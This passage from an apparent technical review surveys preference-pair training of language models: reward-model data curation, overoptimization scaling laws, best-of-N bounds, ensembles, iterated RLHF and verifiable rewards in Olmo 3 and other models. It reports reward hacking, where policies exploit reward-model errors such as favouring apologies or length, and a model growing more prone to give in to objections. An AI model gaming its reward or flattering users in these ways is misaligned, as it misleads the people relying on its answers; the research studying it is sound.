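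Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public collections and focused on removing or correcting bad labels. Human annotators checked some of the pairs, using search engines, code execution and other AI models. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. The team trained a reward model on the results and used its errors to choose which pairs to examine next. After eight rounds, they had about a million checked pairs. For the rest, they used reward models to confirm the existing labels and sent doubtful pairs to the language models.

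The best reward model trained only on the 26 million selected pairs is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style, the Llama-based model scores 92.8 and the Qwen3-based version scores 82.6. The two versions are the same size and learned from the same pairs, so performance still depends heavily on the starting model.

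The Llama-based model also matches Arena users' votes 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open models. This suggests that models can learn people's tastes in chat answers, and that the lack of a trend in Wang and colleagues' results may have more to do with StackExchange votes than with a general limit. However, the public preference collections are much more similar to the test than StackExchange is.

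In an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the small set that Liu and colleagues had started with, but training on 290,000 pairs from the checked data was enough to beat the best earlier open model. Some discarded pairs also helped once the team reversed their labels. An experimental version of the Llama-based model that was also trained on these pairs averages 88.6 on the seven benchmarks. Because models made most of the checking decisions, they may have passed on their biases. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

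The quality of the human work also mattered. The starting reward model averaged 71.0, and labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included outside tools. In a related test, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models as judges on a large scale, and those might do better.

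## How much is gained from more comparisons

Careful checking made each of Liu and colleagues' comparisons more useful, but a developer can also collect more comparisons. How much that helps depends on how far optimization can raise a reward model's score before the score stops tracking quality. This is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where the reward model only picks among the policy's answers and the policy stays unchanged.

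### High scores and good answers

If a model writes 16 answers to the moon prompt, the one with the highest score will probably be better than average. If it writes thousands, the top score will be higher still, but that answer may have won because the reward model badly overrates it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Thousands of answers will probably include an apology, even if 16 don't. As the number of answers grows, the top score keeps rising, but the true quality of the chosen answer rises at first and then stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

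Choosing from more answers also takes the output further from what the policy would normally write. The KL divergence for best-of-N has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Choosing from 16 answers spends 1.8 nats, and choosing from 1,000 spends 5.9.

The first systematic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It marked the better answer in each pair, and smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues could then optimize against a proxy and check the result with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score rose above its starting value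 by

d(α − βd) for best-of-N

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N quality would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, and fall back to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

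Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If they were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, they would only slow the rise, halving it if they varied as much as quality itself. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, it may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and so give high scores to answers that are far too long.

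More comparisons made the proxies more reliable. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of data affected the results.

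DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human ones. As the models drifted from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When the penalty for drift was small, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of the data, and the remaining comparisons made them worse.

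Results with larger models suggest that when a reward model improves, the policy gains only part of the improvement. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. More training data improved the reward models' picks in best-of-N selection, and new prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts. Reinforcement learning gained much less than best-of-N. The policy improved quickly at first, then gained little from more training data, although the reward kept rising. In one comparison, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. The reward models had also been trained on labels of right and wrong answers in math and coding, so even this gain didn't come from preference pairs alone.

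### A bound on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for the amount of data. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap, and therefore how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their rewards. If a new policy has learned from M comparisons and moved at most K nats from the starting policy, its average gain in true reward is at most

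σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

K limits the reward because very good answers are rare. If rewards are normally distributed, the probability of a reward at least t standard deviations above average shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). Making the policy write such answers every time takes about t²/2 nats, the negative logarithm of that probability. With K nats, the policy can therefore get about √(2K) standard deviations above average.

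The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because it limits how many answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess for its reward is the average. Even if the policy had the exact reward of every compared answer, it could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed, that answer's reward is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The actual limit is tighter, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, not their exact rewards. The bound holds however the policy uses the data, with or without a reward model.

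With p = 1, the most favorable value, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 5.16σ. A thousand times as many raise the limit by 23%, to 6.36σ. Drift can limit the gain further. Selecting from 8,192 answers produces 8.01 nats of drift, which caps the gain at 4.0σ no matter how good the reward model is. A perfect judge choosing among 8,192 normal draws would come close to that cap, gaining about 3.8σ.

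The limit set by the amount of data is looser. Aouad and colleagues show that comparing every pair in a fixed set of answers, which reveals the full ranking, achieves part of the gain. With 300,000 comparisons, this method can rank 774 answers, the best of which would average about 3.2σ above the mean. With a thousand times as many comparisons, it can rank about 24,500 answers, and the best would average about 4.1σ. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises both the upper limit and what this method achieves by only about a quarter.

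The unit σ measures how much the starting policy's own answers vary in quality. An answer 4σ above a weak model's average may still be worse than a strong model's typical answer, so even a large gain in σ may not bring a policy near the frontier.

### Testing the shape of the curve

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. One fixed chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated all the answers. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs for each prompt. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any N.

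These peaks grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. This curve had an R-squared (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.97 to 0.99 without label noise, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The results were nearly the same when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the answers by their scores, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning, instead of picking one. Curves proportional to M or to its square root fitted much worse.

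A plain logarithm is harder to rule out. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fit almost as well as the square root of log M without noise (R-squared of 0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better with noise. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise. Going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add about 85% of the rise already seen between 600 and 300,000 under the square root, and about 111% under the plain logarithm. Either way, developers would need a thousand times the data to roughly repeat a gain they had already made. Dou and colleagues' loss curves for POLAR were similarly flat.

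The experiment tests the shape of the curve much better than its height. The fit leaves the starting level and the slope free, so it doesn't show that the gain approaches the theoretical limit. With p = 1, drift rather than data would set the limit from about 1,500 comparisons onward, but the measured peaks kept rising well beyond that. Either comparisons carry over poorly between prompts, which would mean a much smaller p, or the proxies were still well below the limit and approaching it slowly. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

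The rewards weren't normally distributed either. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, bad answers scored further from the average than good ones. The formula still fitted, which suggests that the slow growth doesn't depend on an exact normal distribution. But the experiments didn't involve training a policy or having people judge answers.

### Getting more out of the same comparisons

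Some remedies for overoptimization use the same data more cautiously. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They reasoned that the models would tend to give similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to strange ones. Suppose three models score a plain moon answer 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and an odd one 4.0, 0.5 and 3.9. The odd answer has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.0, but the plain answer wins 1.9 to 0.5 if only the lowest score counts.

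Using the ensemble's lowest score eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average score. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably. Gao and colleagues had found that the KL penalty only acted like stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

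A related approach changes how the answer is selected. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that ordinary best-of-N overoptimizes when N is large, and offers a more pessimistic selection rule whose results don't get worse as N grows. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead uses the policy's internal states to update the reward model during training, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both limiting drift and changing the reward, because less optimization doesn't fix a bad reward and a reshaped reward still fails if optimized hard enough.

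Aouad and colleagues' bound still applies to all of this, because it covers every way of using a given set of comparisons. Ensembles and cautious selection bring the policy closer to that limit, and the size of Coste and colleagues' gains suggests that ordinary methods can fall well below it.

### New comparisons from a better policy

The bound assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance and that the starting policy stays fixed. Choosing each pair based on earlier results would help somewhat, even if rewards were independent. A knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 answers with 300,000 comparisons, for a gain of about 4.6σ instead of 3.2σ. But it can't pass the 5.16σ limit, because an answer that nobody has compared is still an average answer.

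A more important difference between this world and real language models is that, in real models, training on some answers changes the quality of others. An improved policy therefore writes new answers that are better on average, and comparisons between them start from a higher level. If every round began with the same spread σ, ten rounds of 30,000 comparisons would have a combined limit of about 47σ, compared with 5.16σ for one round of 300,000. The spread probably shrinks as the policy improves, because the answers of a policy that usually answers well differ less in quality.

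Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation with their own formula. If k rounds of reinforcement learning divide a total distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, the final gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

For a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of gain. If each round instead covers a fixed distance, every round adds the same gain and the total gain has no upper limit. Whether repeated rounds can exceed the bound therefore depends on whether later rounds are as productive as the first.

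*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether fresh comparisons help. It ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger gold model as judge. Each round collected comparisons between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts and trained a new reward model. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had drifted about 200 nats. By the fourth, this collapse had disappeared, even when the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, and there were no more of these than in the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without an increase in their number, as they did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with DPO. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

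Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from its SFT version in every round. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Restarting avoids this problem, but it also gives up some of the progress that would make repeated rounds powerful. With a larger reward model, starting partway between the old and new policies worked better than before, so the plateau may partly be due to the models' small size.

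*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits from fresh comparisons. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of a human judge. Their method updates the policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and 100 small additions to the policy's reward model predict which answer would win in each possible pair. The judge sees the pair on which these predictions differ most. When the task was to label the sentiment of a comment, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." was useless, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral." was informative.

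With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons between the starting model's answers. That saves a lot of labeling, but the gain in quality may be modest. By Aouad and colleagues' formula with p = 1, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 10%. Asghari and colleagues also predict that the method will eventually match ordinary training on a billion comparisons with only a million. Their runs stopped at 200,000, so this prediction extends the curve for ordinary training 5,000-fold. The curve also measures how often the trained model beats the starting model, and that rate can approach 100% while quality improves slowly.

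Choosing comparisons this way has some theoretical support. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) directs comparisons toward the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. It proves that the total shortfall from the best policy after T comparisons grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive setting that balances reward against drift. The average shortfall per comparison therefore shrinks toward zero. With β = 1, making eight times as many comparisons halves the upper bound on that average. But the proof assumes a fixed set of possible answers, so it covers finding the best answer in that set but not learning to write better ones.

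The bound is therefore best read as a limit on what one fixed set of comparisons can do for one starting policy. Repeated rounds can in principle go beyond it. The experiments show that repeated rounds make comparisons more useful, but they don't show that the gains continue with each round. Repeated rounds also depend on a judge who can still recognize the better answer. A gold model can rank any two answers by its own standard, however good they are, but Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex. They suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better and asking a person to check the explanation.

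## Comparisons and automatic checks in the training of leading models

For some tasks, a computer can check the result, so nobody has to recognize the better answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a learned reward model. Several developers of strong open models now use RLVR after training on preference pairs, or instead of such training.

### How an automatic check becomes a reward

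Suppose a prompt asks how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The answer is 24. The policy writes eight solutions, and a short program takes the final answer from each and compares it with 24. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind, which uses algebra software to recognize equivalent forms of an answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for the right solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Ettinger and colleagues therefore dropped such groups. For their smaller model, before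 training, they also removed any problem that it solved in more than five of eight attempts.

A coding task might be to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The check runs the policy's program on several lists and compares the outputs with the right ones. A program that sorts the list and takes the next-to-last entry correctly returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, but for 5, 5, 4 it returns 5 instead of 4. Ettinger and colleagues tried both rewarding the share of tests passed, which gives a program that passes three tests out of four 0.75, and rewarding only a full pass, which gives it 0.

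A preference pair carries different information from an automatic check. The check gives two wrong counts of the divisors of 360 a score of 0 each, but a preference pair still ranks one above the other. The check gives two right counts a score of 1 each, even if one comes from a clear derivation and the other from a lucky guess, whereas a judge comparing them could prefer the derivation.

Once a problem has a reference answer, checking a solution takes almost no computation, and nobody has to read it. Writing the solutions takes far more. In the Olmo 3 training runs for reasoning models, solutions averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the run for the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines to write them and eight to update the model. DPO on fixed pairs avoids this computation. Coding problems also need tests. For most of their coding data, Ettinger and colleagues had models write a solution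 and a set of tests for each problem, and kept the problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests.

A fixed check is harder to fool than a learned score, but it covers only what its designers thought to include. If no test for finding the second-largest number contains a repeated entry, a program that mishandles repeats can pass every test. A correct check can also be too narrow. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required format, it got better at following them and worse at chat. Mixing in mathematics, coding and chat prompts prevented most of this damage. They also left out the KL penalty, which had been important with learned reward models, and saw no overoptimization from doing so.

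The main limitation of automatic checks is that they only work for some kinds of prompts. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning data for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, about 80% came from mathematics, coding and precise instructions. The rest were general chat, where a program can't check whether an answer is good. For those prompts, another language model, Qwen3 32B, graded each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

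### The judge's ceiling

One argument for automatic checks is that comparisons can improve a model only up to the level that its judges can recognize. In preference training, an answer's quality affects the model only through the judge's choice between two answers, and that choice reflects quality only if the judge can tell them apart. Suppose one proof has an error on its fortieth line that the judge can't find, and another proof has no error. The judge then chooses at random or for some other reason, such as which proof reads better. Once all the model's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect, more comparisons no longer push it toward correct ones.

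This ceiling is above the point where judges start to make mistakes. If a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap between the answers is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the better answer. The judge's unreliability slows learning, but enough pairs will still reveal the gap. At 50% the gap is zero. A consistent bias, such as favoring a worse answer because it is more persuasive, can lower the rate to 40%, where the gap is −0.41 and training makes the policy worse.

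The argument also makes the overly strict assumption that a policy learns only what the judge recognized in each pair. In delta learning, some students surpassed both of their teachers although no judge had read the answers. Similarly, a policy that learns from easy proofs to justify every step may make fewer errors in proofs that are too hard for its judges, though the judges couldn't confirm the improvement.

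Another reply is that judging is often easier than writing, so a judge can recognize work well above what the judge could write. This argument is good for summaries but weaker for long proofs, where checking can take nearly as much skill as writing.

In the work on Skywork-Reward-V2, human labels improved the reward model far more when the annotators had outside tools, so assistance can help people better judge the answers of existing models. It is not yet known whether assistance will still be enough as the answers get harder.

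Rubrics divide the judgment into smaller ones. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge, usually a language model, scores each item separately. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to models that search for information and write research reports. The judge gives each criterion an integer grade from 0 to 4, which becomes a score s between 0 and 1, and each criterion has a weight w. The rubric reward for a report y is the weighted average

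R(y) = Σ w s(y) / Σ w

Suppose a report on why a bridge collapsed names the failed part (weight 3, grade 4), cites the inspection record incompletely (weight 2, grade 2) and omits a comparison with earlier collapses (weight 1, grade 0). Its reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.67. A judge who couldn't rank two long reports as a whole may still be able to answer these narrower questions.

Some criteria don't need a judge model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that process both images and text, sends each criterion to either a fixed program or a judge model, depending on what the criterion requires. The fixed checks, together with limits on what the judge model sees, reduced the number of wrongly approved answers that a policy could exploit, without making the scoring less accurate. The method also beat ordinary RLVR on average across three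 sets of training data.

Rubric training can carry over to new tasks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, for one pass through a set of customer support tasks with rubric rewards. Its score rose by 11.4 percentage points on similar tasks that it hadn't trained on, and by 6.8 points on a benchmark of long tasks with software tools, such as managing servers and grading coursework. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. These gains are relative to the same model before the training, so they don't show that rubrics work better than preference pairs.

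A rubric raises the limit that the judge places on the policy but doesn't remove it, because the policy gets no reward for a quality that the rubric omits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, frontier models wrote the rubrics, so a developer who already has the best model faces the same difficulty as with POLAR's reference answers. Automatic checks are also limited, because someone has to know the final answer or write good tests, though nobody has to be able to follow the policy's reasoning.

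### Olmo 3 after each stage

Olmo 3 is unusually informative because the Allen Institute for AI released its data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The Think models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards.

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, SFT used about 2.25 million prompts, with reasoning and answers largely from two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DPO used 200,000 pairs, each with an answer from Qwen3 32B marked as better than one from Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model with reinforcement learning for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300. The table gives scores for both kinds of 32-billion-parameter model.

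| Benchmark | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RLVR | Think, longer RLVR | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
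| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO clearly improved more than the tone of the answers. It raised the Think model's programming score by 6.1 points and nearly tripled the Instruct model's score in competition mathematics. RLVR then brought its largest gains in areas with automatic checks, above all mathematics and following precise instructions. DPO also raised the chat scores, by 9.5 points for the Think model and 27.5 for the Instruct model, but reinforcement learning then reversed some of the gain in the Instruct model and, after the longer run, all of it in the Think model. The team ended the longer run because it ran out of computing resources, not because the model had stopped improving,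 so more training might have increased RLVR's contribution.

RLVR doesn't necessarily correct the faults that DPO introduces. Blank and colleagues found that during DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model became more likely to give in to objections, and that this increase persisted through RLVR, the final stage.

These scores don't show whether RLVR alone could have produced the gains from DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with and without DPO beforehand. The averages cover ten benchmarks.

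| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points when no RLVR followed and by 2.2 points when it did, so the gains from the two stages overlapped only a little. On following precise instructions, however, the model trained with both did no better than the one trained with RLVR alone (82.3 against 82.8). The averages come from a single run of each version, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The experiment also tested only one length of RLVR, and a longer run might have recovered more of the gain lost by skipping DPO.

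### Contrast in the Olmo 3 pairs

The Instruct models were trained on a more varied set of pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter version, about half the pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off. For nearly all the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

At first, the model trained on the judged pairs scored slightly lower on average than one trained on an older dataset, even though Ettinger and colleagues had used newer models in the pool and a better judge. They suspected that nearly all the answers from the new pool were strong, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected ones. They therefore included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter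 model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older judged dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 |
| Newer models and judge, weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

Making the rejected answers worse added 2.0 points, so the contrast between the answers matters. The benefit of combining both kinds of pairs is less general than the averages suggest, because about two-thirds of the final 2.8-point gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

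The results for the Think models were similar. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9. The pairs still relied on a model stronger than the student, since Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests.

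Scores on chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while the mathematics score was still improving at that point. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the number of pairs. They also limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers in their chat data to 100 tokens. This made the model's answers shorter and lowered some of its scores after DPO, particularly in mathematics, but the model performed better after RLVR. They suggest that answering concisely helped the model make better use of the fixed length limit during reinforcement learning.

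### When preference training lowers the scores

Training on good pairs can still fail for reasons unrelated to their content. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, applied DPO to a 16-billion-parameter model, using preference data from the Olmo 3 project. Plain DPO ran normally, but the resulting model was less accurate than the SFT model. The same recipe did not cause this loss of accuracy in a model with a conventional design.

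Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small subnetworks, or experts, and two further experts process every token. Load-balancing mechanisms adjust the router during training to spread tokens more evenly across the experts. The team had tuned these mechanisms for earlier stages, which made far larger updates to the model. The peak learning rate in DPO was 1,250 times lower than in SFT, so the load balancing could change the routing much faster than the preference pairs changed the rest of the model.

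The router's top-ranked expert differed between the SFT and DPO models for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With load balancing off, DPO raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 71.58 to 72.67. Reinforcement learning and a final merging step then raised it to 73.22. The initial failure thus came from an interaction between DPO and the model's design, although it could easily have been blamed on the pairs without these further tests.

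The reinforcement learning stage of Instella-MoE also shows that the benefit of an automatic check can be narrow. Because the model was already strong in mathematics, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues trained it only on prompts with checkable instructions. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 73.2 to 65.2. They recovered the lost performance with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. The model trained on checkable instructions was the teacher for prompts of that kind, and the DPO model was the teacher for all others. The student scored 83.7 on IFEval, keeping most of the gain, and 73.4 on AIME 2025.

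### Recipes without a DPO stage

Some strong models don't have a separate stage of training on preference pairs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, using SFT followed by GRPO. It then combined more than ten of them into a single model by on-policy distillation. The student π minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists π₁, π₂ and so on:

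loss = Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

For tasks with checkable results, the specialists' rewards came from rules and test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual scalar reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy graded its own answers, and reinforcement learning improved both its grading and its answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this worked better and needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a policy that grades its own answers may overlook errors it made in writing them.

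*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new algorithms. It attributes essentially all of the improvement from this training to larger, more varied and more easily verified sets of tasks and practice environments. This is the developer's own assessment, but the Olmo 3 results also showed that changes to the data mattered a great deal.

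Some developers still use learned scores. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, reward models that score a finished answer, and generative reward models. The rules are precise but apply to few qualities, while the generative models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. The recipe also includes answers written by people, to keep the model's style natural.

Far less is public about the closed models. OpenAI described the training of InstructGPT in detail in 2022, but Liu, Ranjan and colleagues note that the data and methods behind current closed models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, remain opaque. Companies also publish research on preference training, such as the Google DeepMind experiments with fresh comparisons, but don't show how much of it they use in their products. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of these models' ability comes from preference pairs.

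The fully open models can't fill this gap, because they compete with smaller models than the leading ones. Olmo 3.1 Think, the version with the longer RLVR run, scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9 for Qwen3 32B and 78.8 for a newer Qwen3 model of the same size. It trailed both Qwen3 models by about 10 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues compare Instella-MoE mainly with small models and say that closed models have set the state of the art. Olmo 3.1 Think and Instella-MoE are among the strongest fully open models of their size, but that is a much weaker claim than equaling the best models overall.

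### Whether RLVR adds ability

Even where RLVR raises scores, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers examine this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

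Suppose a model solves one problem in 2% of its attempts and another in 1%. RLVR raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero, because the model no longer produces the unusual approach that sometimes worked. Average pass@1 rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the trained model solves 50% on average and the original about 38%. With 256 attempts, the original solves about 96% and the trained model still solves 50%. In this example, training makes the model far more useful in practice but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

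Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, suggests that some of the gains come from models solving on the first attempt problems they could already solve within many attempts. According to Ettinger and colleagues' summary of this work, RLVR can have this effect under certain conditions.

Their own experiments provide some evidence that RLVR can do more. They applied it directly to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or DPO, on about 13,300 mathematics problems. Both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and they conclude that the training took the model beyond its initial abilities. They had removed test problems from the training data, and they also ran a control that assigned rewards at random, whether or not answers were correct. In some other models, random rewards have worked nearly as well as real ones, possibly because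 the models had already seen the test problems. Scores didn't improve in the control, which makes that explanation unlikely here.

In a similar test, the 7-billion-parameter Think model did better after DPO than after SFT at every number of attempts up to 32. This suggests that training on preference pairs can also help a model solve more problems within a moderate number of attempts. This kind of evidence was missing for the weak pairs in delta learning.

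But 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter. In the example with two problems, the trained model was still ahead at 32 attempts and far behind at 256. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so a few problems can change the result. RLVR also depends on earlier training. When Ettinger and colleagues applied it to two early base models, the one that had seen too little reasoning data didn't learn to write longer solutions or to backtrack and check its answers. RLVR can apparently somewhat extend the range of problems a model can solve, but only if the model already has some useful behavior to build on.

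### Whether pairs are enough, and what they add

None of these recipes relies on preference pairs alone. All of them start from a base model trained on an enormous amount of text, then add SFT and some form of reinforcement learning. That doesn't prove that pairs alone would be insufficient, because the experiment that could settle the question may not have been run. A developer who knows that several stages work together has little reason to spend a frontier-sized budget on training a model without most of them.

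The pair format is probably not the main obstacle. An automatic check can mark one solution as right and another as wrong, which gives a contrasting pair. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO on such pairs did as well as GRPO. Pairs can therefore be used to train on a verifiable reward, and a judge's ability doesn't limit the training when a check supplies the mark. Training is harder when the pairs depend on someone's opinion, particularly for a developer who has no stronger model to write or judge the answers.

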